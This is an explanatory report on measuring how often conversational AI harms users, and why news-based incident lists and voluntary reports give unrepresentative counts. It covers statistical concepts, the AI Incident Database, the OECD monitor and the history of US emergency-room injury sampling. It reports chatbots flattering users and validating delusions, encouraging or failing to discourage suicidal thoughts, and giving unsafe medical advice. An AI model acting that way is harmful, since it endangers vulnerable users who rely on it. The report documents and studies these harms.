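# Representative surveillance of harm from conversational AI

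## What harm surveillance measures

Conversational AI systems, commonly called chatbots, are programs that hold open-ended conversations with people. They include general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and companion characters designed for an ongoing personal relationship, such as those on Replika and Character.AI. About half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). One in ten adults uses them for emotional support or advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

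In public health, surveillance means continuously and systematically collecting and analyzing data on harm in a population, not watching individuals. Health agencies have long used it to track infectious diseases, drug side effects and injuries from consumer products. Most public counts of harm from chatbots instead come from incident lists such as the AI Incident Database, which collect individual events, mostly from news stories. These lists count only reported harms, so measuring how often harm occurs requires different data.

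### The harms in question

Six kinds of harm come up repeatedly. The gravest is self-harm, where a chatbot may encourage a suicidal user or fail to direct them to help. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research in which chatbots recognized distress well but often did not refer users to resources. Some users develop or deepen delusions in long exchanges with a chatbot that affirms their false beliefs, a pattern some writers call "AI psychosis". Dependence means emotional reliance with features of addiction, such as craving, withdrawal and neglect of other people. Dangerous medical advice can harm a user who acts on a confident but wrong answer about symptoms or treatment. Sexual content reaching minors includes simulated sexual acts, which the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* lists among chatbot harms. Help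 with fraud differs from the other five because the swindler uses the chatbot, and the victim may never have used one.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, describes the mental health harms of AI chatbots in a *Science & Tech Spotlight* dated November 20, 2026. It reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, and that the Food and Drug Administration has authorized no chatbot for mental health care. General-purpose chatbots tend to agree with and flatter users, a trait known as sycophancy, and GAO notes that there is no universal way to turn it off. Some developers added guardrails after reports connected their products to self-harm, but experts warn that some of these guardrails may not work.

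The one-fifth figure measures use, so it indicates how many young people a bad answer could reach but not how many have been hurt by one. The Congressional Research Service attributes this gap to the available evidence, much of which comes from short-term studies or from the companies' own disclosures.

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) screened 3,137 articles for *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and kept 119. The conceptual papers among them list 22 types of risk, but the reviewers found it unclear how often these risks occur and how they affect users. They describe cases reported in the news and unproven lawsuit allegations as "neither population-representative nor causal".

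The evidence is weak in different ways for different harms. In 18 of the 29 empirical papers on chatbots as mental health support, researchers sent test messages to a chatbot and graded the replies. These tests can show that a chatbot is able to produce a dangerous reply, but not how often real users get one, because real users write differently and bring long chat histories. The tests also can't show what users do after a dangerous reply, which they may ignore. There is more data on dependence, but it relies on questionnaires that have not been validated against clinical assessment. On one questionnaire, 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence, a share high enough to cast some doubt on the questionnaire. The direction of cause is also uncertain. In a study that followed 3,843 adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later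 anxiety or depression. The review found seven papers on delusions, six of which had no original data.

For medical advice, researchers have measured the share of chatbots' test answers that are unsafe, which is closer to a frequency of harm. Rachel Draelos and colleagues had sixteen physicians rate 888 answers from four chatbots to questions written in the style of real patients. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that the physicians judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe and 13.5% of those from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. Turning these shares into a rate of harm would also require knowing how often people ask such questions, and how often they follow a bad answer and suffer for it.

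### Three tasks

Monitoring harm involves three tasks that people often treat as one. An imaginary town of cyclists will serve as the example for these tasks and for the statistics below.

Finding a new hazard means learning that a kind of harm exists. If the front fork of a bicycle snaps under one rider, one clear report is reason enough to inspect others of the same model, even if the rider was unusual or most people would not have reported it. Incident lists, doctors' case reports and lawsuits suit this work, but statistical estimation is poorly suited to it because an analyst has to name a harm before counting it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that their method, which estimates trends from public data, will not identify new mechanisms of harm.

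Investigating one event means finding out how and why it happened. After a bike crash, an engineer examines the broken fork, the road and the rider's speed. When the event involves a chatbot, the investigator wants the conversation log, the model version, the safeguards in force at the time and the person's medical history. Both investigations need detailed evidence about the one case, and a survey of other riders or users would add little.

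Estimating how often a harm occurs is the only one of these tasks that needs representative data, meaning data from which an analyst can draw conclusions about the whole population. An engineer who examines a snapped bicycle fork, however thoroughly, cannot tell from it whether cycling in the town is more dangerous than it was last year. For chatbots, analysts need representative data to judge whether a new safeguard worked, whether one product harms more of its users than another, and whether teenagers run a higher risk than adults. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that monitoring needs surveys and data from the companies when a harm is too diffuse, private or personal for people to report. They include conversations about self-harm in that group.

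Readers who confuse spotting hazards with measuring how often harm occurs make two kinds of mistake. Some take a growing incident list as proof that danger is rising. Others dismiss the lists as unrepresentative, but a list does not need to be representative to help spot hazards.

### The vocabulary of frequency

*Exposure* is the amount of use during which harm could occur. Suppose the town has 20,000 cyclists who make 4 million trips a year. The *harm rate* is the number of cases divided by exposure over a stated period. If 1,000 cyclists a year have a fall that needs treatment, one fall each, the harm rate is 250 per million trips, or 50 per thousand cyclists. A written rule, the case definition, must specify which falls count as cases. Both rates are correct, but they can change differently. If everyone rides twice as often and just as carefully, the rate per cyclist doubles while the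 rate per trip stays the same.

Analysts can count chatbot exposure in users, conversations or hours, and a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which they used. They can also define exposure more narrowly. Mengesha and colleagues, who define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur", count only conversations in which a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Exposure to fraud is harder to count because the exposed population is the people whom swindlers target, and no one has a list of them. Attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported, so Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend when they tried their method on deepfake scams.

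*Incidence* is the number of new cases in a period, here 1,000 falls a year. *Prevalence* is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time. If an injury takes about five weeks to heal, roughly a tenth of a year, then some 100 cyclists are injured on any one day, and the prevalence is 0.5%. In a steady state, the number of people affected at any time is about the incidence multiplied by the average duration. Incidence suits sudden events such as suicide attempts. Prevalence is better for dependence, which has no clear onset and may last for months, and both measures are needed for delusions.

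Interviewing all 20,000 cyclists would cost too much, so the town takes a sample. It draws the sample from a list called a *sampling frame*, in this case a register of bicycle owners. People who only borrow bicycles are not on the register, so they can't be selected, however carefully the town draws the sample. In a *probability sample*, every unit on the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the town draws 1,000 names at random, each owner has a one in twenty chance of selection, and each person drawn represents twenty owners. Fifty of them report a fall, so the town multiplies fifty by twenty and estimates that 1,000 owners fell.

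A second sample would probably not contain exactly fifty fallers. This chance variation is called *sampling error*, and it arises because the town observes a sample instead of everyone. In about 19 samples out of 20, the number of fallers would be between 37 and 63, so the estimate would be between about 740 and 1,260. A sample four times as large would roughly halve the range of estimates. Rare harms are harder to estimate. If a harm affects 15 people in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain only one or two of them, or none.

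*Selection bias* is a systematic error that arises because the cases in the data differ from those left out. Suppose the town skips the register and questions 1,000 customers at a bicycle repair shop. Many are there because they have just crashed. If 150 report a fall, the town will put the yearly total at 3,000, three times the true figure. Questioning 10,000 customers would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

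Estimates of chatbot use for mental health vary with the group surveyed. Stanford SPIRALS's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* cites a representative survey of 2,000 American adults in which 24% reported having used chatbots for mental health purposes, and another survey in which 49% of people with self-reported mental health issues did. These figures could both be right because they describe different populations, but applying the 49% to the general public would about double the estimate. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients at a German outpatient clinic, reports a similar range in earlier work, from roughly 25% to 50%, with some samples from the general population and others made up only of chatbot users.

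### Why a count can rise while risk falls

*Recording probability* is the chance that a harm that occurred enters a given data source. If the town newspaper reports 10 of the year's 1,000 falls, its recording probability is 1%. A simple identity then ties any count to the quantities behind it:

**recorded cases = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

The identity holds if each record is one real case and no case appears twice. Mengesha and colleagues likewise argue that a raw incident count mixes the scale of use, how often harm occurs per unit of use, and how likely people are to notice and report it.

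If a chatbot's use doubled from one year to the next, its harm rate fell by a fifth, and press interest tripled the chance that a harm reached the list, the number of listed harms would be 4.8 times as high even though the risk had fallen.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 100 million | 200 million | × 2 |
| Harm rate (per million conversations) | 50 | 40 | × 0.8 |
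| Harms that occurred | 5,000 | 8,000 | × 1.6 |
| Recording probability | 1% | 3% | × 3 |
| Recorded cases | 50 | 240 | × 4.8 |

Recorded cases rise 4.8-fold and the number of people harmed rises by 60%, even though the risk of harm per conversation falls. The 4.8-fold rise therefore measures neither the risk per conversation nor the growth in the number of people harmed. A company that advertised the lower rate and a critic who pointed to the larger number of people harmed would both be right. A health service would have to plan for that larger number whatever the rate per conversation.

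Correcting the count for use alone is not enough. An analyst who knew that use had doubled, and assumed that reporting was steady, would divide 4.8 by 2 and conclude that the risk per conversation had risen to 2.4 times its earlier level, when it had actually fallen by 20%. The list may also shrink in a year when harm grows, if editors lose interest in chatbot stories. Because the count depends on three unknown factors, they cannot be calculated from the list alone.

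Something like the invented case may have happened. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users' conversations seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure tripled, while the rate of bad responses fell by about 45%. The number of individual cases they found in the AI Incident Database rose from two to six over the same two years.

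The levels in that estimate are uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that rate to every other company's chatbots. The shares of bad responses come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so they probably overstate the ordinary rate. The direction of change is somewhat more reliable, but when the researchers allowed for rough margins of error, their simulation gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. Dividing the six database cases by the 4 million conversations would not give a recording probability, because the database cases are suicides, self-harm and suicidal thoughts in particular people, while the 4 million are poor replies, most of which may have injured nobody. Finding the recording probability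 would require a second count of the same harm from a source that does not depend on voluntary reports.

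## What news-based lists and voluntary reports miss

The two best-known public lists of AI harm are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Volunteers and editors compile the first by hand, and software compiles the second. Both cover AI of every kind, from driverless cars to face recognition, so chatbots account for only part of each. Both also depend on the news, so a harm that no journalist writes about is unlikely to appear in either.

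### How an article becomes an entry

An AIID entry usually begins when someone submits a link to a news article through a web form. An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "to people, property, or the environment where an AI system is implicated". A driverless car that runs a red light without hitting anyone counts as a near harm. If the incident is already in the database, the editor attaches the article to it. Otherwise the incident gets a new number.

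Few people contribute to these lists. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, and most contributors send in articles they happen to read instead of searching for them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and that the most prolific were current or former editors. One of them said they stopped looking for more articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

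By the end of July 2026, the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,618. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new numbers for May to July, up from 108 in the roundup for the three months to January. Data entry was therefore 37% faster, but this is weak evidence about the pace of harm because editors often log events long after they happen. The roundup for February to April 2026, for example, includes deepfake videos of Croatian public figures that date from 2023 and 2024. Fewer reports came in during 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limits on data collection, not to a decline in incidents.

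The OECD monitor uses language models for work that people do at the AIID. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that starts with Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor retrieves the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. A third model, o3-mini, uses three of the articles to write a title, a summary and details such as country and severity. It also compares the event with the ten most similar entries already in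 the monitor to determine whether to merge them. OECD puts the daily yield at around 10 incidents and hazards in one passage and at 30 in another.

The monitor collects articles about an event for four days and is likely to record later articles as a separate event. Coverage of a single death linked to a chatbot can continue for months or years, from the first report to a lawsuit and a settlement, so the monitor may count the same death more than once.

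In mid-September 2026 the OECD monitor held roughly 17,000 incidents and hazards, about ten times as many as the AIID. Earlier that year, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, so more than a third of the entries described no actual harm. The two lists probably draw on much the same news, which suggests that most of the gap comes from their methods. The OECD also points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share accounts for growth in AI news but not in AI use, so it isn't a harm rate.

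### Six filters between a harm and a list

Suppose a retired man in Porto asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his blood thinner before a dental operation, follows its bad advice and has a stroke. For the stroke to appear on a news-based list, someone must notice the harm, link it to the chatbot and tell someone else. A journalist must then find it newsworthy and publish it in a language the list covers, and whoever runs the list must accept the article. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar process that loses cases at each step.

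A family notices a stroke at once, but slower harms often go unnoticed, and so unreported, because nothing visibly happens at any one moment. Dependence can build up over months, and a person with delusions may be the last to recognize them.

The link to the chatbot is easier to miss. Hospital staff learn that the man stopped his medicine, but they have no reason to ask who advised him. After a suicide, the conversation may remain unread on a locked phone. Fraud victims can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a convincing message. Even a relative who finds the whole conversation may not know whether the harm would have happened without it, and Paeth and colleagues accept that this sometimes can't be known.

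News-based lists and voluntary reports include a case only if someone discloses it. Shame and the wish for privacy probably keep many cases of self-harm unreported, as well as sexual conversations that minors hide from their parents. The company may hold the full log, but few laws require it to report what it contains.

Newsrooms prefer harms that are sudden, surprising and new. They are more likely to cover a teenager's suicide followed by a lawsuit than an old man's stroke after he stopped taking a pill. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 31,252 English-language articles about AI from outlets in six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most attention. Risks from human-AI interaction, which include overreliance on chatbots, received less. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they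 selected because the rest were missing or behind paywalls, so their sample leans toward free news sites. Priorities also varied by country, so news from one country may miss harms reported in another.

Language barriers exclude more cases. Richards and colleagues describe the AIID's sources as almost exclusively English, although some contributors use translation software to find others. A story about the man in a Portuguese regional paper would be unlikely to be included. A few people can quickly widen this coverage. The AIID's batch for February to April 2026 contains a run of deepfake cases from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, perhaps only because someone had started looking there.

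Finally, the list's own rules favor events with a date and an identifiable victim. Paeth and colleagues admit that harms spread across thousands of people are among the hardest to enter, especially when no single person can show an injury. This difficulty carries over to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which uses a language model to rate the severity of each AIID incident in 13 categories, including psychological harm. Its ratings do not capture harms that build up across many events.

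The probability that a harm is recorded is the product of its chances of passing each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones. If half of all cases passed each of the six filters, one case in 64 would reach the list. Small differences in these chances also compound. If a sudden, public harm had a 60% chance at every filter and a slow, private one had a 40% chance, about 4.7% of the public cases and 0.4% of the private ones would be recorded. If the two harms were equally common, the list would show about eleven public cases for every private one.

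### What the filters do to the picture

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents that involved minors. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from a third public repository, AIAAIC, and only 47 from the AIID. The incidents involve many kinds of AI, including a school weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun.

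Sexualization was the most common direct harm, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use and 69 for self-harm. The filters could produce this ranking even if compulsive use were the more common harm. When pupils circulate fake nude images of a classmate, there are pictures, a known victim, a school and often a police investigation. When a child can't stop talking to a companion character, there is no event for a reporter to cover. Jiao and colleagues warn that their counts don't measure incidence and that private, slowly accumulating harms are underreported. They still tie each of their five policy priorities to a dominant pattern in the same data. The priorities may be right, but the counts can't show which problem affects the most children.

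Records of work-related harms have a similar problem. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both lists in August 2024. The OECD monitor returned 600 incidents affecting workers in the United States since January 2023, more than a third of which were future threats. Ledford found 57 incidents affecting workers in the whole AIID, but that count covers all countries and years, so the two can't be compared directly. The OECD entries clustered in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage. Ledford warns that dependence on news may over-represent that sector.

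The AIID had no label for workers, so Ledford searched it by keyword. All six incidents retrieved with "scheduling" concerned labor, but only 11 of the 33 retrieved with "compensation" did. Different keywords would have produced a different starting set of incidents. Searching the lists for harm from chatbots has the same problem, since a report may call the product an assistant, a companion, an app or simply AI.

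### A comparison with compulsory crash reports

Driverless cars allow a test of how closely a news-based list tracks events. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report any collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AIID's driverless-car incidents month by month. The state received up to 22 reports in a month, while the AIID never had more than four incidents in any month.

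The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Either series therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the series against each other to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199, at a lag of two months, which is still too weak to distinguish from chance.

They also assigned every month to one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion", using first the AIID and then the state's reports. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced a match in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

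**kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062**

The AI Incident Database (AIID) contained no driverless-car incidents in 54% of months, yet the state received at least one collision report every month. A program that searches for abrupt changes found five in the state's series and three in the AIID's, and only two of them coincided.

Abraham and colleagues give the overlap between the two series as 85 months, but the dates they state, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74. One of these must be wrong, so the exact figures may need correction. A correlation of 0.123 would be indistinguishable from chance over either period. The series may also cover different things. The AIID figures appear to include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the researchers exclude only later in the paper. The state's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would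 mention. Some of the mismatch therefore probably comes from comparing different kinds of event, not from journalists' choices.

Chatbot harm also differs from a car crash, which happens in public at a known time, leaves damage and involves a vehicle whose operator the state can identify. A harmful conversation has none of these features. News-based lists probably capture chatbot harm no better than they capture crashes, and perhaps worse, but no one can check this because there is no compulsory record of chatbot harm.

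### How one entry can swamp a count

The filters make a list's count too low, but counting entries carelessly can make it far too high. The six individual self-harm cases that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AIID for 2025 are what was left of a much larger count. They had used a language model to pick out entries on chatbots and self-harm and, because some AIID entries cover hundreds of cases, to estimate how many harms each one described. The model found two entries and two harms for 2024, and 12 entries and between 10,014 and 110,025 harms for 2025.

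Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people. Three described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad replies, so no vulnerable user had received them. The other three summarized broader claims: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harms such as suicide. The last two account for almost all of the total.

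The OECD monitor had the same trouble in another form. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025, but after they removed general stories and merged duplicates, three cases remained. The growth from 2024 to 2025 depends almost entirely on the rule for counting:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AIID: harms as estimated by the model | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000 to × 55,000 |
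| AIID: cases of individual people | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| OECD monitor: separate individual cases | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

Mengesha and colleagues caught the problem because they read the entries. Someone who only graphed the totals would have seen an apparent catastrophe in 2025. The number of individual cases tripled in both lists, which is more believable, but with so few cases, one more lawsuit or magazine investigation could change the trend. Statistical corrections for reporting delay and media attention would not have fixed the totals, because the error lies in what each entry represents.

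### Voluntary reports

Forms that let people report harm themselves can capture cases that would never make the news, but people still have to notice the harm, blame the chatbot, know that the form exists and decide to fill it in.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers discarded 52 of the 237 responses because they were blank, duplicated, too brief or otherwise unsuitable. Affected people wrote 95 of the remaining 185 accounts, and people close to them wrote the other 90. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts (55%) described delusions, and that in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Many respondents also described isolation, broken relationships, lost jobs or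 admission to hospital. Four of the second-hand accounts reported a suicide.

The 55% figure covers only people who found a support group's form and wanted to report harm, so it is not the share of all chatbot harms that involve delusions, much less the share of users who develop them. Dividing the 185 reports by the number of chatbot users would not give a rate of harm either, because nobody knows how many affected people never saw the form. ChatGPT appears in 68% of the accounts, but with 900 million weekly users it would appear most often even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals.

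The results also depend on who reports. The share of accounts that mentioned isolation differed by 54 percentage points between first-hand and second-hand reports, and the share that mentioned loss of insight differed by 38, so the overall percentages would change with a different mix of users and relatives. People who have lost insight are poorly placed to report it, and relatives may write mainly about severe cases. The results also depend on which questions the forms contain. A previous psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of the first-hand accounts but 9% of the second-hand ones, and the form for relatives had no question about it.

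Most of the reported harms began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained the ability to remember earlier chats. This timing is a reason to examine those changes, but Morrin and colleagues caution that it may just reflect growing use. The form also opened in August, when harms from the preceding months were fresh in people's minds. Morrin and colleagues present the study as early detection of a possible danger and say that it does not estimate prevalence or cause.

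Medicine has much longer experience with voluntary reports, which doctors and patients send to regulators when they suspect a drug has caused side effects. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

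That range makes it hard to convert reports into cases. If 94% of cases go unreported, 100 reports represent about 1,700 cases. At 82% they represent about 560, and at 98% they represent 5,000. An estimate based only on the reports could therefore be wrong by a factor of nine, even if the true rate is within the range found by the middle half of the studies. If, for example, a publicity campaign cut the unreported share from 98% to 96%, the number of reports would double even if the number of cases stayed the same.

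Drug reporting has advantages over chatbot reporting. The doctor usually knows which drug the patient took, in what dose and when, and regulators maintain a permanent channel for reports. A chatbot user may have used several products whose versions changed without notice, and may not remember the conversation accurately. A form on a support group's website is unlikely to capture a larger share of cases than a national drug-reporting system, although no study has measured that share.

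### What the lists are good for

The people who run the lists claim less for them than some readers do. The OECD accepts that its monitor probably captures only some incidents. Paeth and colleagues argue that uncertainty about facts should not stop anyone from recording AI incidents, since people in aviation and cybersecurity record incidents despite it. They aim to make similar incidents less likely, and one informative entry can be enough for that. For example, the AIID's record of a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet warns anyone planning a similar service of that danger.

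This defense is sound for hazards that produce at least one striking case, but weaker for slow and private harms, which may pass none of the filters and so never appear on the list. Even the harms that are listed have usually been found first by a journalist or a plaintiff. The lists are useful because they keep scattered reports in one place, so that someone investigating a second case can find the first.

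Richards and colleagues defend the AIID on other grounds. They studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and accept the criticism that news articles contain too little technical detail for engineers to learn from. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses by the responsible parties, but only five were official responses, and even those lacked that detail. Richards and colleagues value the database as a record of who was harmed, who reacted and what followed. Its articles about a New Jersey high school where pupils circulated fake nude images of classmates show how parents organized, how the police investigation stalled for lack of images and how state and federal lawmakers took up the issue, a history that no hospital sample would contain.

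Richards and colleagues also look for patterns across incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Cases in which neither the developer nor the user of the AI was known made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a tagged response. The researchers suggest that having no one to hold responsible may itself have moved people to act. The difference could also come from how cases enter the database. Public outcry attracts journalists, so an anonymous deepfake that provoked no outcry may never have been recorded, and those that were recorded seem unusually likely to provoke a response. The researchers acknowledge the sampling bias and limit their claims to the documented incidents, but comparing groups within the list can still mislead if the groups entered it in different ways.

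Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can draw conclusions from the AIID that a statistical model can't. From its entries on driverless cars, they identified the arrival of Waymo's cars in California in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. The entries therefore contain useful context, but this was not a blind test, because the researchers already knew the industry's history. They also assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that changes in total risk come mainly from changes in mileage. As they acknowledge, their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. An expert who made the same assumption about chatbots could not use this method to find out whether a new model is more harmful than the old one.

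Mengesha and colleagues use the lists as a lower bound because the true number of harms can't be smaller than the number on record. They consider the bound reasonable for most harms even if a list overcounts some incidents, because so many others go unreported. But a valid bound needs real, distinct cases that meet the definition. In their own figures, the 77 OECD entries covered only three separate cases, so 77 was not a lower bound on the number of people harmed, and the 10,014 estimated harms in the AIID were not a lower bound either. The AIID also accepts alleged harms, so its six individual cases mean that at least six people were the subject of an allegation, not that chatbots injured at least six.

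When those conditions are met, a lower bound can refute a claim that a harm never happens, and it gives investigators named cases to examine. It can't show a trend, because "at least two" in 2024 and "at least six" in 2025 would both be true even if the real numbers had fallen from 900 to 600. Mengesha and colleagues found that, at current levels of reporting, the bound usually has little effect on whether they classify a risk as rising or falling.

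## How product-injury surveillance became a probability sample

In the 1960s, US officials knew that lawn mowers, toys and glass doors injured people, but they had no reliable way to count the injuries. Since the early 1970s, they have estimated the number of injuries with the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects records from a sample of hospital emergency departments. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a small federal agency that sets safety standards and issues recalls, runs the system.

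### What officials relied on before 1971

*Establishment of a National System for Surveillance of Injuries* (Kraus, 1972) reported that officials got most of their information about accidents from death certificates, and that descriptions of the object that caused an injury were often missing or incomplete. A national health survey suggested that about 300 of every 1,000 Americans had an injury each year that needed medical treatment, but it lacked the detail researchers needed to study causes. A few states also collected some data.

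Lawmakers mostly acted after disasters. At a June 1970 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970), the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, traced the Flammable Fabrics Act to the deaths of young women whose imported sweaters had caught fire. He called this approach "hit and miss". Like a list compiled from news reports, it favored dramatic harms over common ones.

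The hearing concerned the final report of the National Commission on Product Safety, a temporary body that President Lyndon Johnson had appointed in 1968. The commission estimated that household products caused 20 million injuries, 110,000 permanent disabilities and 30,000 deaths each year. These totals were probably rough, because its chairman, Arnold Elkind, told the senators that it had found no reliable sources of data on such injuries. The commission had also tested a system in which several hospitals near Washington and Memphis sent records to a central data bank by touch-tone telephone. Elkind considered the experiment a success and hoped to expand it into an early warning system, but a few hospitals near two cities couldn't represent the country.

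The US Public Health Service, where Kraus worked, had started its own surveillance project in 1968. The team chose emergency departments because most seriously injured people probably go there first, and staff can question the patient or a witness while memories are fresh. Kraus accepted that the project would miss people who saw a private doctor, went straight to a hospital ward, or died and were taken to a coroner.

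Identifying the object behind an injury proved harder than Kraus's team expected. In a field trial, people filling in the form confused the object that caused the accident with the one that caused the injury. Suppose a child spills gasoline near the pilot light of a furnace and the child's clothes catch fire. The clothes cause the burn, but a form that lists only the clothes omits the gasoline and the furnace. The team therefore gave the form separate spaces for all three.

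### Cuts and recovery

*The NEISS Sample (Design and Implementation) from 1979 to 1996* (Schroeder and Ault, 2001) dates the first NEISS to the last two months of 1970. Its designers drew a sample of 119 hospitals to represent all general hospitals with emergency departments in the 48 contiguous states. The Food and Drug Administration began recruiting the hospitals in May 1971, and CPSC took over the system when the agency opened in July 1973. A CPSC press release (2026) dates the design to 1972, but Schroeder and Ault's history is more detailed and matches CPSC's own account from 2000.

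A 1978 redesign called for a sample of 130 hospitals, which CPSC planned to recruit in two halves over two years. CPSC never had the money for the full sample and started with 74. Budget cuts in 1984 reduced the number to 64, and hospital closures reduced it to 62 by early 1989. Each small hospital in the sample represented 102 hospitals under the reduced design, instead of the 55 planned under the full design. The smaller sample was still random, so the cuts did not by themselves bias the estimates, but they did make them less precise.

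CPSC updated its hospital list in 1990, which brought the sample to 65 hospitals, and expanded the sample to 91 in January 1991. It added only medium-sized and larger hospitals because they treat more patients, so each supplies more cases. The agency wanted the extra cases partly for its detailed investigations, because finding enough victims of any one product had taken a long time.

In 1995 CPSC added nine children's hospitals and gave their cases a weight of zero, so the cases did not affect the national estimates. Investigators could still use them to find new hazards and interview families. Two years later, a new sample included children's hospitals as a separate stratum.

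### Choosing the hospitals

CPSC buys its sampling frame from the American Hospital Association. The 2020 list contained 4,723 eligible emergency departments with 155.7 million visits a year, according to CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information*. CPSC divided the departments into five strata, one for children's hospitals and four for other hospitals grouped by number of visits, and sampled each stratum separately.

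If CPSC had drawn 100 hospitals at random from the whole list, it would have expected about 63 small hospitals, six very large ones and one or two children's hospitals. It instead drew from each stratum separately and got 11 very large hospitals and eight children's hospitals. Weights correct for the resulting differences in hospitals' chances of selection. A hospital's basic weight is the number of hospitals in its stratum divided by the number selected, so each small hospital in the sample represents 69.4 hospitals (2,984/43) and each very large one represents 26 (286/11).

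| Stratum | Visits a year | Hospitals on list | Selected | Basic weight | Reporting in 2024 | Weight after non-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | Any number | 65 | 8 | 8.1 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Small | Up to 33,280 | 2,984 | 43 | 69.4 | 31 | 96.3 |
| Medium | 33,281–56,995 | 860 | 26 | 33.1 | 18 | 47.8 |
| Large | 56,996–92,195 | 528 | 12 | 44.0 | 10 | 52.8 |
| Very large | 92,196 or more | 286 | 11 | 26.0 | 10 | 28.6 |
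| Total | | 4,723 | 100 | | 77 | |

The last column assumes that all 100 selected hospitals still have emergency departments. CPSC also orders the hospitals in the sampling frame by location to spread the sample across the country, according to its *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions*.

CPSC drew this sample in 2021 with a method that kept as many of the existing hospitals as possible while preserving the statistical design. These hospitals already have contracts and trained coders, and a stable sample makes trends easier to follow. Recruitment has been slow, and by January 2025 only 77 of the 100 selected hospitals were taking part.

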